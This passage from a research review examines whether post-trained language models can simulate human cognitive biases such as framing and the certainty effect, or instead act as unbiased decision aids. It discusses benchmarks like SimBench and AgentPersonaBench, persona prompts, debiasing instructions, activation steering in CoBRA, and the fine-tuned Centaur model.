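If post-training narrows a model's answers, it should improve predictions on questions where people nearly all agree and worsen them where people are divided. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern using a benchmark that combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Models predict what share of a group chose each option. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing that every option is equally popular.

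One study compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by *entropy*, a measure of disagreement scaled from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered scores. For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24.

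This fits the tilting formula, but it isn't strong evidence that base models have learned how divided groups behave. A model that has learned nothing about people but spreads its probability evenly will do well whenever they are evenly split. The best base model Hu and colleagues tested scored only 15.9 overall, so its predictions were not much better than an even spread.

The best simulators on this benchmark were post-trained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training lowered scores by 1.7 points by making predictions too narrow but raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.7. They suspect the benefit comes from models following instructions better, including the instruction to answer as a particular group.

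Some of the gain may come from how the predictions were obtained. Base models' predictions came from next-word probabilities, while post-trained models were asked to write down percentages. When post-trained models' predictions also came from next-word probabilities, every post-trained model tested did much worse, and many scored far below zero. A post-trained model may accurately estimate that 40% of people would choose B and still give B a probability of 8% when it has to pick an answer.

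Shapira and colleagues took every model's predictions from its next-word probabilities, the method that worked badly for post-trained models on SimBench, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Their result shows that post-trained models' next-word probabilities predict human behaviour poorly in long games, but the same models might do better if asked to estimate percentages. Neither study tested this. For now, a researcher with a single survey question has good reason to ask a large post-trained model for percentages, while one who needs next-word predictions in a long game should try a base model.

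SimBench also gives some support to the idea that disapproved behaviour disappears from a model's picture of people. On questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, but their breakdown by dataset covers only the five best models, all of them post-trained, so it doesn't show whether base models do better. The models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with approval.

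Scores from different stages of training suggest that rewards aren't the only cause. OLMo 2 is a family of open models with a published version from each stage. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then train on preferences between answers. This preference training uses DPO, which aims at the same tilted probabilities as the formula above.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
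| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After imitating example answers | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

In the two larger models, the score fell when they learned to imitate answers and rose again with preference training. Preference training lowered the score only in the smallest model. The measure switches from next-word probabilities to written percentages between the first two rows, so some of the initial fall could be because the models were bad at writing percentages. That can't explain the later rise, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the narrowing effect alone.

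### Does post-training add biases or reveal them?

Neither study measured a bias effect, but earlier work did, and found that post-training could make models more like people. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the *certainty effect*, an extra attraction to guaranteed outcomes. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair multiplies both probabilities in the first by four, which should not change the choice under expected utility theory.

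Scores for the effect measure how much the share of safer choices rose when the safer option became certain. GPT-3's base model scored 0.00. A version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.24, and a later version that was also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. The believability of a conclusion was also more likely to affect tuned models' judgements of whether an argument was logically valid.

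A score of zero doesn't mean that the base models were rational, because a model that ignores the content of a question can't respond to its framing either. In another task, GPT-3's base model nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. On the logic problems, the tuned GPT models were both more accurate and more biased than the base model, so tuning may have made them respond to more of the question, including the parts that mislead people. The researchers also collected answers differently for the two groups. They chose the most likely of a fixed set of answers for base models and read the text that tuned models wrote, although a small check on tuned models gave similar results with both methods.

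These models are now several years old, and the pattern had already begun to change with GPT-4. GPT-4 showed a weaker certainty effect than the most biased version of GPT-3 when both saw one example first (0.20 against 0.43), but a stronger tendency to let an inferior third product affect its choice between two others. As Bini and colleagues later found with larger models, progress towards the rational standard on one kind of question doesn't necessarily extend to another.

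The 2023 study couldn't show whether tuning had created the biases or brought out something already in the base models. To find out, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same instructions should have similar biases if the instructions caused them, while models with the same base should if the base model mattered more.

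The base model mattered more than the instructions. A *silhouette score* runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.028 when grouped by instructions. Both are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but grouping by base model also scored higher for models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

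Tuning still affected bias in both models, but the direction depended on the model it started from. The original OLMo's certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. A developer therefore can't rely on the same instruction data to remove a bias from every model. The experiment varied only the instructions, not rewards, so it doesn't test the tilting formula. The two main models also have different architectures, which may account for some of the difference attributed to their original training.

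### Better than a base model, but still too rational

A post-trained model can predict people's choices better than its base version and still expect people to be too rational. The lottery result can therefore be consistent with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that post-trained models make this error. Suppose two models predict the share of people who choose the higher-value option in three lotteries.

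| Lottery | People | Post-trained model | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 89% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 99% | 65% |

The post-trained model's predictions have a correlation of 1 with people's choices, compared with 0.5 for the base model, so it scores higher on the measure that Shapira and colleagues used. But it overestimates how often people choose the better option by 24 percentage points every time, while the base model's average error is about 8 points.

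The two studies also differed in whether models reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues found the strongest match with expected value when models did so. Shapira and colleagues used only immediate predictions and didn't report how closely the lottery predictions followed expected value. The post-trained models may have done better on the lotteries because they were better at predicting typical human departures from expected value, such as the certainty effect, and not because people chose rationally.

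Reasoning doesn't always make simulations more rational or less accurate. Hu and colleagues found that it made little difference across their 20 datasets. More reasoning effort raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0, while reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Most of those questions have no expected value to calculate, so the problem Liu and colleagues found may be largely confined to questions that look like arithmetic.

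## Can a prompt or persona switch one model between the roles?

Prompts can shift a model towards either role, but in the tests so far the shift is rarely complete. A model imitates a person better when given that person's earlier decisions, though its answers still vary too little. When a model gives advice, telling it to avoid biases reduces some and can worsen others, and longer reasoning doesn't reliably help.

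### One model with two targets

The two targets for the disease problem no longer conflict once the input includes a role cue. The same model can show a 50-point effect for the psychologist and none for the health official. Similarly, a doctor can tell a colleague what most patients believe about antibiotics, then give the next patient correct advice.

To switch roles in response to a prompt or persona, a model has to interpret the cue correctly. "What would you choose?" could be a request for advice or a question to a simulated participant. The model must also be capable of both behaviours, and it may not be. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, post-trained models predicted bargaining worse than base models did, even when the prompt asked what a participant had decided. Finally, the model has to keep the behaviours separate, even within one conversation. For example, the health official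 might ask how the public will react to each wording and then ask which programme to fund.

Suppose a bias produces a 50-point effect in people and should produce none in a decision aid. A model can do both jobs perfectly but acts in the wrong role 10% of the time. As a simulator, it shows an average effect of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45 points. As an aid, it shows 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 points.

| Time spent in the wrong role | Effect as simulator | Effect as aid | Sum of squared errors |
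| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 points | 0 points | 0 |
| 10% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.005 |
| 25% | 37.5 points | 12.5 points | 0.031 |
| 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 0.125 |

At 50%, the cue is useless and the result matches the best single compromise. At 10%, the total squared error is 25 times smaller. A researcher who planned an experiment around the simulated 45 points would recruit about 30% more people than necessary, instead of four or five times as many. But at least 5 in 100 people seeking advice would still get a different recommendation because of the wording.

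Testing a model in only one role can't show that it switches, because a model that ignores the cue and always gives advice would make no errors as an aid, even though it would always be wrong as a simulator. Bini and colleagues tried cues in both directions on the same questions. The share of rational answers about preferences differed by only about 8 points between their rational-investor and retail-investor sentences.

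### Instructions and examples from real people

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, tested how much guidance a model needs to behave like a person. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each played 40 sellers, using the demographic details of real participants in earlier experiments. The main task was a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The seller sets a *reserve price* from 0 to 100, the least the winner can pay, and the item doesn't sell if every bid is lower. Each seller played 60 rounds with one, four, seven or ten bidders.

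In theory, the best reserve price is the same for any number of bidders, because it matters only when at most one bid exceeds it, and the seller then in effect faces a single bidder. The average profit from a single bidder is *r* × (1 − *F*(*r*)), where *r* is the reserve price and *F*(*r*) is the chance that the bidder values the item at less than *r*. The experiment used two distributions of valuations. In the first, *F*(*r*) is the cube root of *r*/100, and the best reserve price is 100 × (3/4)³, or about 42. In the second, *F*(*r*) is the cube of *r*/100, and the best reserve price is about 63.

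The table shows the prices that people set and those that the models set without further guidance.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 |

People kept raising the price as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, although there is no theoretical reason to do so. The models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four bidders.

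Feng and colleagues describe the models' default behaviour as rational and profit-maximising. The models earned slightly more than people, 33.0 to 34.5 per round against 32.8, but their average prices were even further below the theoretical best. With a single bidder, who pays the reserve price, GPT-4o set it at only about 2. Without guidance, the models were steadier than people but not clearly more rational.

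Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it left prices close to the default. The simulated sellers' prices stayed tightly clustered in both cases. Giving every simulated seller the same instruction shifts the whole sample together, so it can correct the average without creating the differences found between real people.

Examples of a real person's decisions worked better. The researchers gave each simulated seller one person's decisions from the first 30 rounds and asked it to continue as that person would. They then compared its prices in the remaining rounds with the person's own, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average fell from about 0.62 without guidance to 0.31. The variety of prices roughly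 doubled but stayed below the human level.

Two other versions gave the model the same records but asked it to maximise profit, and one also explained the best strategy. The distance from the person was about 0.40 in both, much smaller than without the records. This may be carry-over in the opposite direction, where an adviser repeats a client's past decisions despite instructions to do better. But the records also included bids and profits, which an adviser should use. Copying people may not have reduced profits here, since people's average price was closer to the theoretical best than the models' was.

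A second task, the *newsvendor problem*, gave clearer results. A seller orders newspapers before knowing demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300. Another copy is worth ordering as long as its price times the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. At a price of 12 and a cost of 9, the best order is 75 copies, because the 75th has a 75% chance of selling and 12 × 0.75 = 9. People tend to order too many when the margin is this low. Without guidance, the models ordered close to the best amount. Direct imitation made their orders more like people's, while the prompts that asked for profit made them steadier and less biased.

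Imitation, though, requires dozens of decisions by the same person in the same task, so it could help a researcher extend an experiment that has already begun, but not pilot a new one.

### AgentPersonaBench

A persona is easier to supply because it doesn't require any earlier decisions. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait in a long personal profile affects what a model does when the task never mentions that trait. For example, a model with a vegan's profile has to choose meals using a questionnaire, a chat, a restaurant website and a desktop program. It passes if everything it chooses is free of animal products. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, and software checks most of the results directly from the model's choices.

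Among 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, passing 84.7% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash at 82.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was last at 50.5%. Weaker models had particular trouble with tasks that tested several traits at once. GPT-6 Luna passed 45.7% of these, compared with 74.4% of single-trait tasks.

The same persona could also hold in one setting and fail in another. The researchers compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that appeared in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of scenarios in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. That is above the 52% expected if failures in different settings were unrelated, so some scenarios were harder for it across settings. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 37.9% in all four. A questionnaire alone is therefore weak evidence that a persona will last through a longer simulation.

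Some failures came from too much ability. Huang, Wang and colleagues call it "capability intrusion" when, for example, a simulated elementary school pupil spontaneously solves formal algebra. They attribute this to a failure to suppress what the model knows, and point out that post-training rewards helpfulness and technical accuracy. This is a clear example of carry-over. The correct solution is useful to a parent who wants help with homework, but not to a teacher who wants to see how pupils will misunderstand a lesson. The example doesn't establish how often this happens.

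### Acting out a trait or simulating a person

In AgentPersonaBench, the right answer comes from the persona's profile, not from human participants. That's reasonable when the profile describes a vegan and the question is what to have for dinner, but real people are less consistent about many other traits. Someone who calls herself cautious still takes some risks, so a model that never took a risk while playing her would misrepresent her, even though it would pass every test of her caution.

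A simulation can follow every persona and still miss a cognitive bias completely. Suppose a silicon sample for the disease problem contains 47 cautious people, who all choose the sure option under both wordings, and 53 bold people, who all gamble under both. The share choosing the sure option is 47% each time. This equals the average of the students' 72% and 22%, but the framing effect is zero instead of 50 points.

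Adding "you are easily influenced by wording" to the profiles wouldn't fix this properly. The model might then show a framing effect, but its size would depend on how strongly the model acted out the instruction. In Bose's benchmark, a persona comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the effect. A researcher could adjust the instruction until the effect reached 50 points, but would need to already know the human result, which is often what the simulation is meant to find.

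We can tell whether a model is simulating a person or following an instruction by checking behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe. If a profile says only that someone is a retired farmer, and the model correctly predicts how strongly retired farmers respond to framing, it has simulated something about them. If the profile also says that the farmer avoids risk, a model that then avoids risk has followed an instruction.

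A strong reaction to a persona is also poor evidence of a good simulation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a further-trained version. In their comparison with human surveys, the trained version always reacted more to changes in the persona, but it could match people less closely than the base model did.

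For example, suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another answer "yes", but a model predicts 10% and 90%. The model ranks the groups correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference. Moving every prediction towards 50% would correct that, and a similar adjustment removed most of the loss in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues found. But it can't correct predictions that put the groups in the wrong order, and those errors remained.

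Zhou and colleagues also tested whether measurements of persona effects carry over to new prompts. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how much the answers moved. They then estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. In all six model pairs they tested, redoing these estimates after rewording the prompt gave better predictions than reusing the old ones with a single overall adjustment. The old estimates often remained useful when only the examples or the country changed. Researchers who have checked a persona prompt against people should therefore check it again after rewording it.

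### Telling a model to avoid biases

The simplest way to cue the decision-aid role is to instruct the model not to be biased. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers subtracted each model's score under a prompt that encouraged bias from its score under a debiasing prompt.

The largest improvement was in the tendency to choose whichever option comes first, with a measure of how little position affects the choice rising by 40.5 percentage points. For judgement biases such as anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the answer to a version of the question without the feature that triggers the bias.

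The 40.5-point gain probably overstates the improvement a user would notice. The comparison was with a prompt that encouraged the bias, so some of the gain may come from that prompt making the bias worse. The measure is also imperfect because a model gets a perfect score if it picks the first option half the time, although the researchers put the rate expected by chance at 36.8%.

An instruction to ignore the order of the options may work well because it's easy to follow, but an instruction to resist an anchor doesn't specify how much to adjust the estimate or what the right number is. Describing a bias can even make the model show it, as Bini and colleagues found when they added a summary of the biases in prospect theory.

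A prompt can also improve answers on average without removing the effect of wording. *DeFrame* (2026) examined prompting methods for reducing social prejudice and harmful replies, a problem that differs from cognitive bias but is also affected by wording. On one set of questions, existing methods lowered the overall rate of harmful replies but often failed to close the gap between positively and negatively worded versions. A decision aid needs a separate test for that gap, because a better average can hide it.

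The user's own words may also cue a model to give a biased answer. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added a biased remark to the end of questions with known answers. Accuracy fell in all four models tested, including GPT-4. These are old models, but the problem applies to any decision aid. The people who most need an aid to correct a bias are likely to express that bias in their questions, and their wording then works against the instruction to be unbiased.

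### More time to reason

If human biases come from quick, intuitive judgement, giving a model more time to reason might reduce its biases. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a plain version and a version designed to trigger the bias. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered them in 12,350 calls, with different limits on how much they could reason.

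Kraishan scored each bias as the shift in the average answer divided by the length of the scale. If the trigger moves the answer from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 to 11, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. The score is positive if the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 0.031 larger with reasoning than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse, but there is no sign that it helps either.

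Within each model, longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias, but some models reasoned only slightly more even when they were allowed to. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero. The study therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the human direction. Four of the other biases went the opposite way in all seven models, but there were just five decisions per bias, and the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. Perhaps the models recognised the bias and overcorrected, but the scores alone can't show this. A reversed bias is bad both for simulating people and for aiding decisions.

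A more specific instruction, to restate every number in the question before answering, looked more promising because anchoring fell on all five items that tested for it. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the instruction had no effect, all five items would move in the same direction about once in 16 tries, so the finding needs a larger test.

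These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who used gambles whose expected value can be calculated with a formula. A typical management decision has no such formula.

Reasoning can also increase position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much an option's position affected the choices of four small models, with zero meaning no effect. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 8B and also increased for models from Mistral and Google. For Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.305 to −1.141, so the preference became stronger and switched to the other position.

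Longer reasoning can also make a model too sure of a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after a little reasoning. With more reasoning, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, because the model recalled or invented details that supported its first guess.

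Some studies find less bias in longer answers, but the extra reasoning may not be the cause. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned for longer on 8 of 9 estimation questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold (the study's term). The first estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

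A similar problem affects Kraishan's analysis of token counts, since a model may reason for longer on questions that bias it more. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. For GPT-5.1, the average size of the shift was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Side effects of personas

Role cues can also change parts of an answer unrelated to bias. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real chatbot users and compared answers with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They also added instructions that software could check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

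The roles reduced strict compliance with these instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Expert depth rose by nearly 20 points in the four Qwen models but hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. Most models also gave slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source. Ji and colleagues linked this to longer answers, because the difference didn't persist when they adjusted for length.

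The loss of compliance matters for silicon samples as well as advice. If a persona makes a model ignore the required format, the researcher's software may discard the answer. If this happens more with some personas than others, the remaining sample no longer has the intended mix of people. The risk may be smaller for multiple-choice questions, since Ji and colleagues found that compliance fell more for instructions about a text's content than for those about its format.

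In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on compliance. They created personalities by changing the activity of selected units inside the model instead of writing a prompt. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every personality raised average compliance with checkable instructions by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but also lowered scores on a test of multi-step reasoning, by as much as 39.5 points.

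The ten personalities included opposites, such as high and low extraversion, but all moved both scores in the same direction. This suggests that much of the change came from interfering with the model rather than from the personality itself. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were much smaller at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, so they may not appear in the largest models.

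## Do steering, fine-tuning or separate models do better than prompts?

Changing a model's internal activity or weights can adjust a bias more smoothly than prompting can, but being able to adjust a bias smoothly doesn't show how much bias people have. The best evidence that a model can closely match people comes from fine-tuning on their recorded choices. Using a separate base model can make simulated conversation more realistic, but the main study of that approach didn't measure cognitive bias.

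### The shopkeeper and the economist

Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) began *CoBRA*, a paper accepted for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, with a pilot on whether a persona can control the size of a framing effect. They described a man called John Lin as either a pharmacy shopkeeper or an economics professor, and also ran each model without a persona. Earlier work suggested that economists would be less susceptible to framing. Each of four models answered 15 versions of a disease problem ten times per persona. In the table, a higher "net bias" means a stronger preference for the positive wording.

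| Model | Shopkeeper | Economist | No persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.3 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0 | 28.7 | 60.0 |

The same economist scored from 27.3 to 63.3, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the economist and the shopkeeper were statistically equivalent, which here means less than half a point apart on a scale from −2 to 2.

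Only GPT-4o mini behaved as the researchers expected, and even that result is weak. Its two personas' answers failed the test of equivalence, but this doesn't establish that they differ. With the published effect size and 150 answers per persona, an ordinary test of the difference would fall just short of significance. The prompts in the appendix also differ in more than the job, since one describes John Lin in the third person and the other addresses the model as "you". The pilot is good evidence that a persona has different effects in different models, but it can't show which model was right because no human economists answered these questions.

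### An index from 0 to 4

CoBRA specifies a bias with a number instead of a verbal description. Its index covers deference to authority, going along with a majority (the *bandwagon effect*), confirmation bias and framing, and uses two adapted classic experiments to measure each. Every question has five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. The index is the average score, weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer.

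| Score of the answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 2.95 |
| Version 2 | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 3.00 |

For version 1, the sum is 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.95. The index is the average of the two versions, 2.975.

An average like this doesn't show the spread of the answers. A model that always gives the middle answer scores 2, and so does a model that picks at random. Zero also isn't always the right target for a decision aid. On one of the authority tests, a model scores 0 only by completely disagreeing with whatever an expert claims, even a harmless forecast of rain in London.

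### Finding a direction and turning a dial

The researcher picks a target on the index, and CoBRA adjusts the model until its score is close enough. The simplest adjustment is a prompt that tells the model to pretend it has the bias at, for example, 30% of the maximum.

*Steering* instead changes the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. To find the change that goes with a bias, Liu and colleagues run the same scenario under three prompts. The first tells the model to pretend it has the bias, the second tells it to pretend it doesn't, and the third adds no instruction. The resulting activations are h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰, respectively. Taking the differences h⁺ − h⁰ and h⁰ − h⁻ cancels much of what the prompts have in common, such as the topic.

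The neutral prompt is included because post-trained models often refuse an instruction to be biased. Without it, the comparison could pick up the difference between refusing and answering, which is unrelated to the bias. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the main direction, v, in which all these differences vary.

When the model answers a new question, CoBRA adds a multiple of v to the activations in the 15 layers where v best separates biased from unbiased contexts:

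h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets how strongly the model is pushed toward the bias. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then λ = 5 gives h′ = (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5), though real activations contain thousands of numbers. Setting λ to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative λ pushes it away from the bias. If λ is too far from zero, the model stops giving valid answers, so the researchers first find the range in which its answers stay valid. A second version of the rule multiplies λ by the overlap between h and v, so it hardly affects contexts unrelated to the bias.

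The fine-tuned version makes a similar change to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues train one copy on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add λ times the result to the original model's weights. For both steering and fine-tuning, other language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only the most extreme responses. Both methods therefore derive their direction from models' biased and unbiased responses, without any data on how biased people are.

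### How well the dial works

The table shows results averaged over eight experiments and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every adjustment moved the index in the intended direction.

| Method | Rank correlation of dial and index | Range of the index | Average change per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbered prompt | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.18 |
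| Steering | 0.94 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| Steering scaled by overlap | 0.89 | 1.84 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 1.86 | 0.10 |

Steering gave the smoothest control, but the numbered prompt covered the widest range. Prompts that described the level only in words, from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias", moved the index by less than 0.26 on average. Much of the improvement over ordinary prompts may therefore come from stating a number on a defined scale, which needs no access to the model's internals. The numbered prompt also worked on an authority test with four models available to the researchers only through a public interface, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

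The averages hide a failure on a logic task that tests for confirmation bias. The scaled version of steering had an average correlation of 0.43 on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.94 across the four models. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a spread that large means that increasing the steering strength reduced the measured bias in at least one model.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether dial settings transfer between experiments. For ten personas, they applied the settings from a framing question about insurance to the disease question. Settings that produced more bias on one question produced more on the other, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for every persona under both kinds of steering. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the two questions have almost identical answer options.

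The rank correlation also tests only order, not level. Suppose people scored 1.2 on the insurance question and 0.8 on the disease question. A setting that brought the model to 1.2 on the insurance question might bring it to 2.0 on the disease question, and the rank correlation could still be perfect.

At any setting, all ten personas had nearly the same index. The researchers count this consistency as a strength, and it helps anyone who wants to hold a bias fixed while varying something else. In a silicon sample, though, it would erase the differences between people. A researcher could restore them by choosing a separate λ for each simulated person, but would need human data to choose the values.

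### Is it the same framing effect?

CoBRA's disease question doesn't measure the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found, because it shows both wordings at once and leaves out the gamble. In CoBRA's version, 600 lives are at stake, and programme A will save 200 people while programme B will result in 400 people dying, so the two programmes have the same certain outcome.

The question has no gamble, so it can't measure the change in willingness to take risks found in 1981. A student who would have switched between the sure option and the gamble could easily notice that A and B are the same, and would then score 0 on CoBRA's index. The 50-point effect found among the students has no equivalent on this scale.

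The question measures whether a model prefers the nicer description when it sees both, and a decision aid should have no such preference. The insurance question is harder to interpret. One statement describes the protection from buying insurance and the other describes the risk of not buying it, so a model might choose the first because it favours buying insurance.

A researcher could set λ to the human level by giving people the same questions, adjusting λ until the model's scores match theirs, and then checking the result in a new experiment with new human answers. CoBRA's evaluation compares models with each other and with the requested setting, but includes none of these steps.

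The paper's final demonstration has the same gap. Simulated social media users read up to 15 negative posts and then wrote their own. Users with a higher bandwagon index wrote more negative posts, while describing the bias in words produced no stable order. Changing the index evidently affects more than multiple-choice answers. But the researchers built in this susceptibility, so the result can't confirm that people respond this way, and they accept that claims about human minds need human data.

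For a model that gives advice, a developer could use the same steering method to reduce the bias, since steering covered nearly the whole scale on the framing questions. The developer would then have to check what else had changed, because the evaluation covers control and consistency but not ordinary ability. In the study by Chen and colleagues, steering models towards personalities also weakened their reasoning.

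### Training on ten million choices

Fine-tuning can train a model directly on people's real choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out every experiment in ordinary language and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions.

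Training changed only added weights, called *low-rank adapters*, equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The researchers held back 10% of the participants and several whole experiments for testing. They scored the model by negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to 56%.

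| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task, one extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models on new participants in all but one experiment. It also did well when a learning task's story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a choice had three options instead of two.

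Training improved the predictions for logical reasoning, but they may still have been no better than chance. The items came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer equal probability would score ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65.

These scores are also a poor measure of bias effects. Suppose 55% of people choose an option under one wording and 45% under another. A model that predicts 50% both times misses the effect, but its average score is only 0.005 worse than a perfect model's. The gap between Centaur and Llama was 0.14, so a model could make most of that improvement and still miss a 10-point bias. A researcher who needs the size of a bias has to measure it directly.

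In most of these tests, the model could see what each person had chosen so far, a record that a simulated pilot study would not have. Binz and colleagues therefore ran Centaur on its own earlier choices in three tasks. In one of them, some people repeat whatever worked last time, some plan ahead, and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated participants covered the same range. This is better evidence of human-like variation than there is for most prompted models, though the task was in Centaur's training data.

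Critics have mostly objected to claims about what Centaur explains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) credits Centaur with remarkable predictions but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. A model can predict a choice without arriving at it the way a person does. For someone who only wants forecasts, this matters less in experiments like those in Psych-101 than in unfamiliar ones, where a model that relies on other regularities in the data could fail because people's actual thinking leads them to a different choice.

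### Does human data damage a decision aid?

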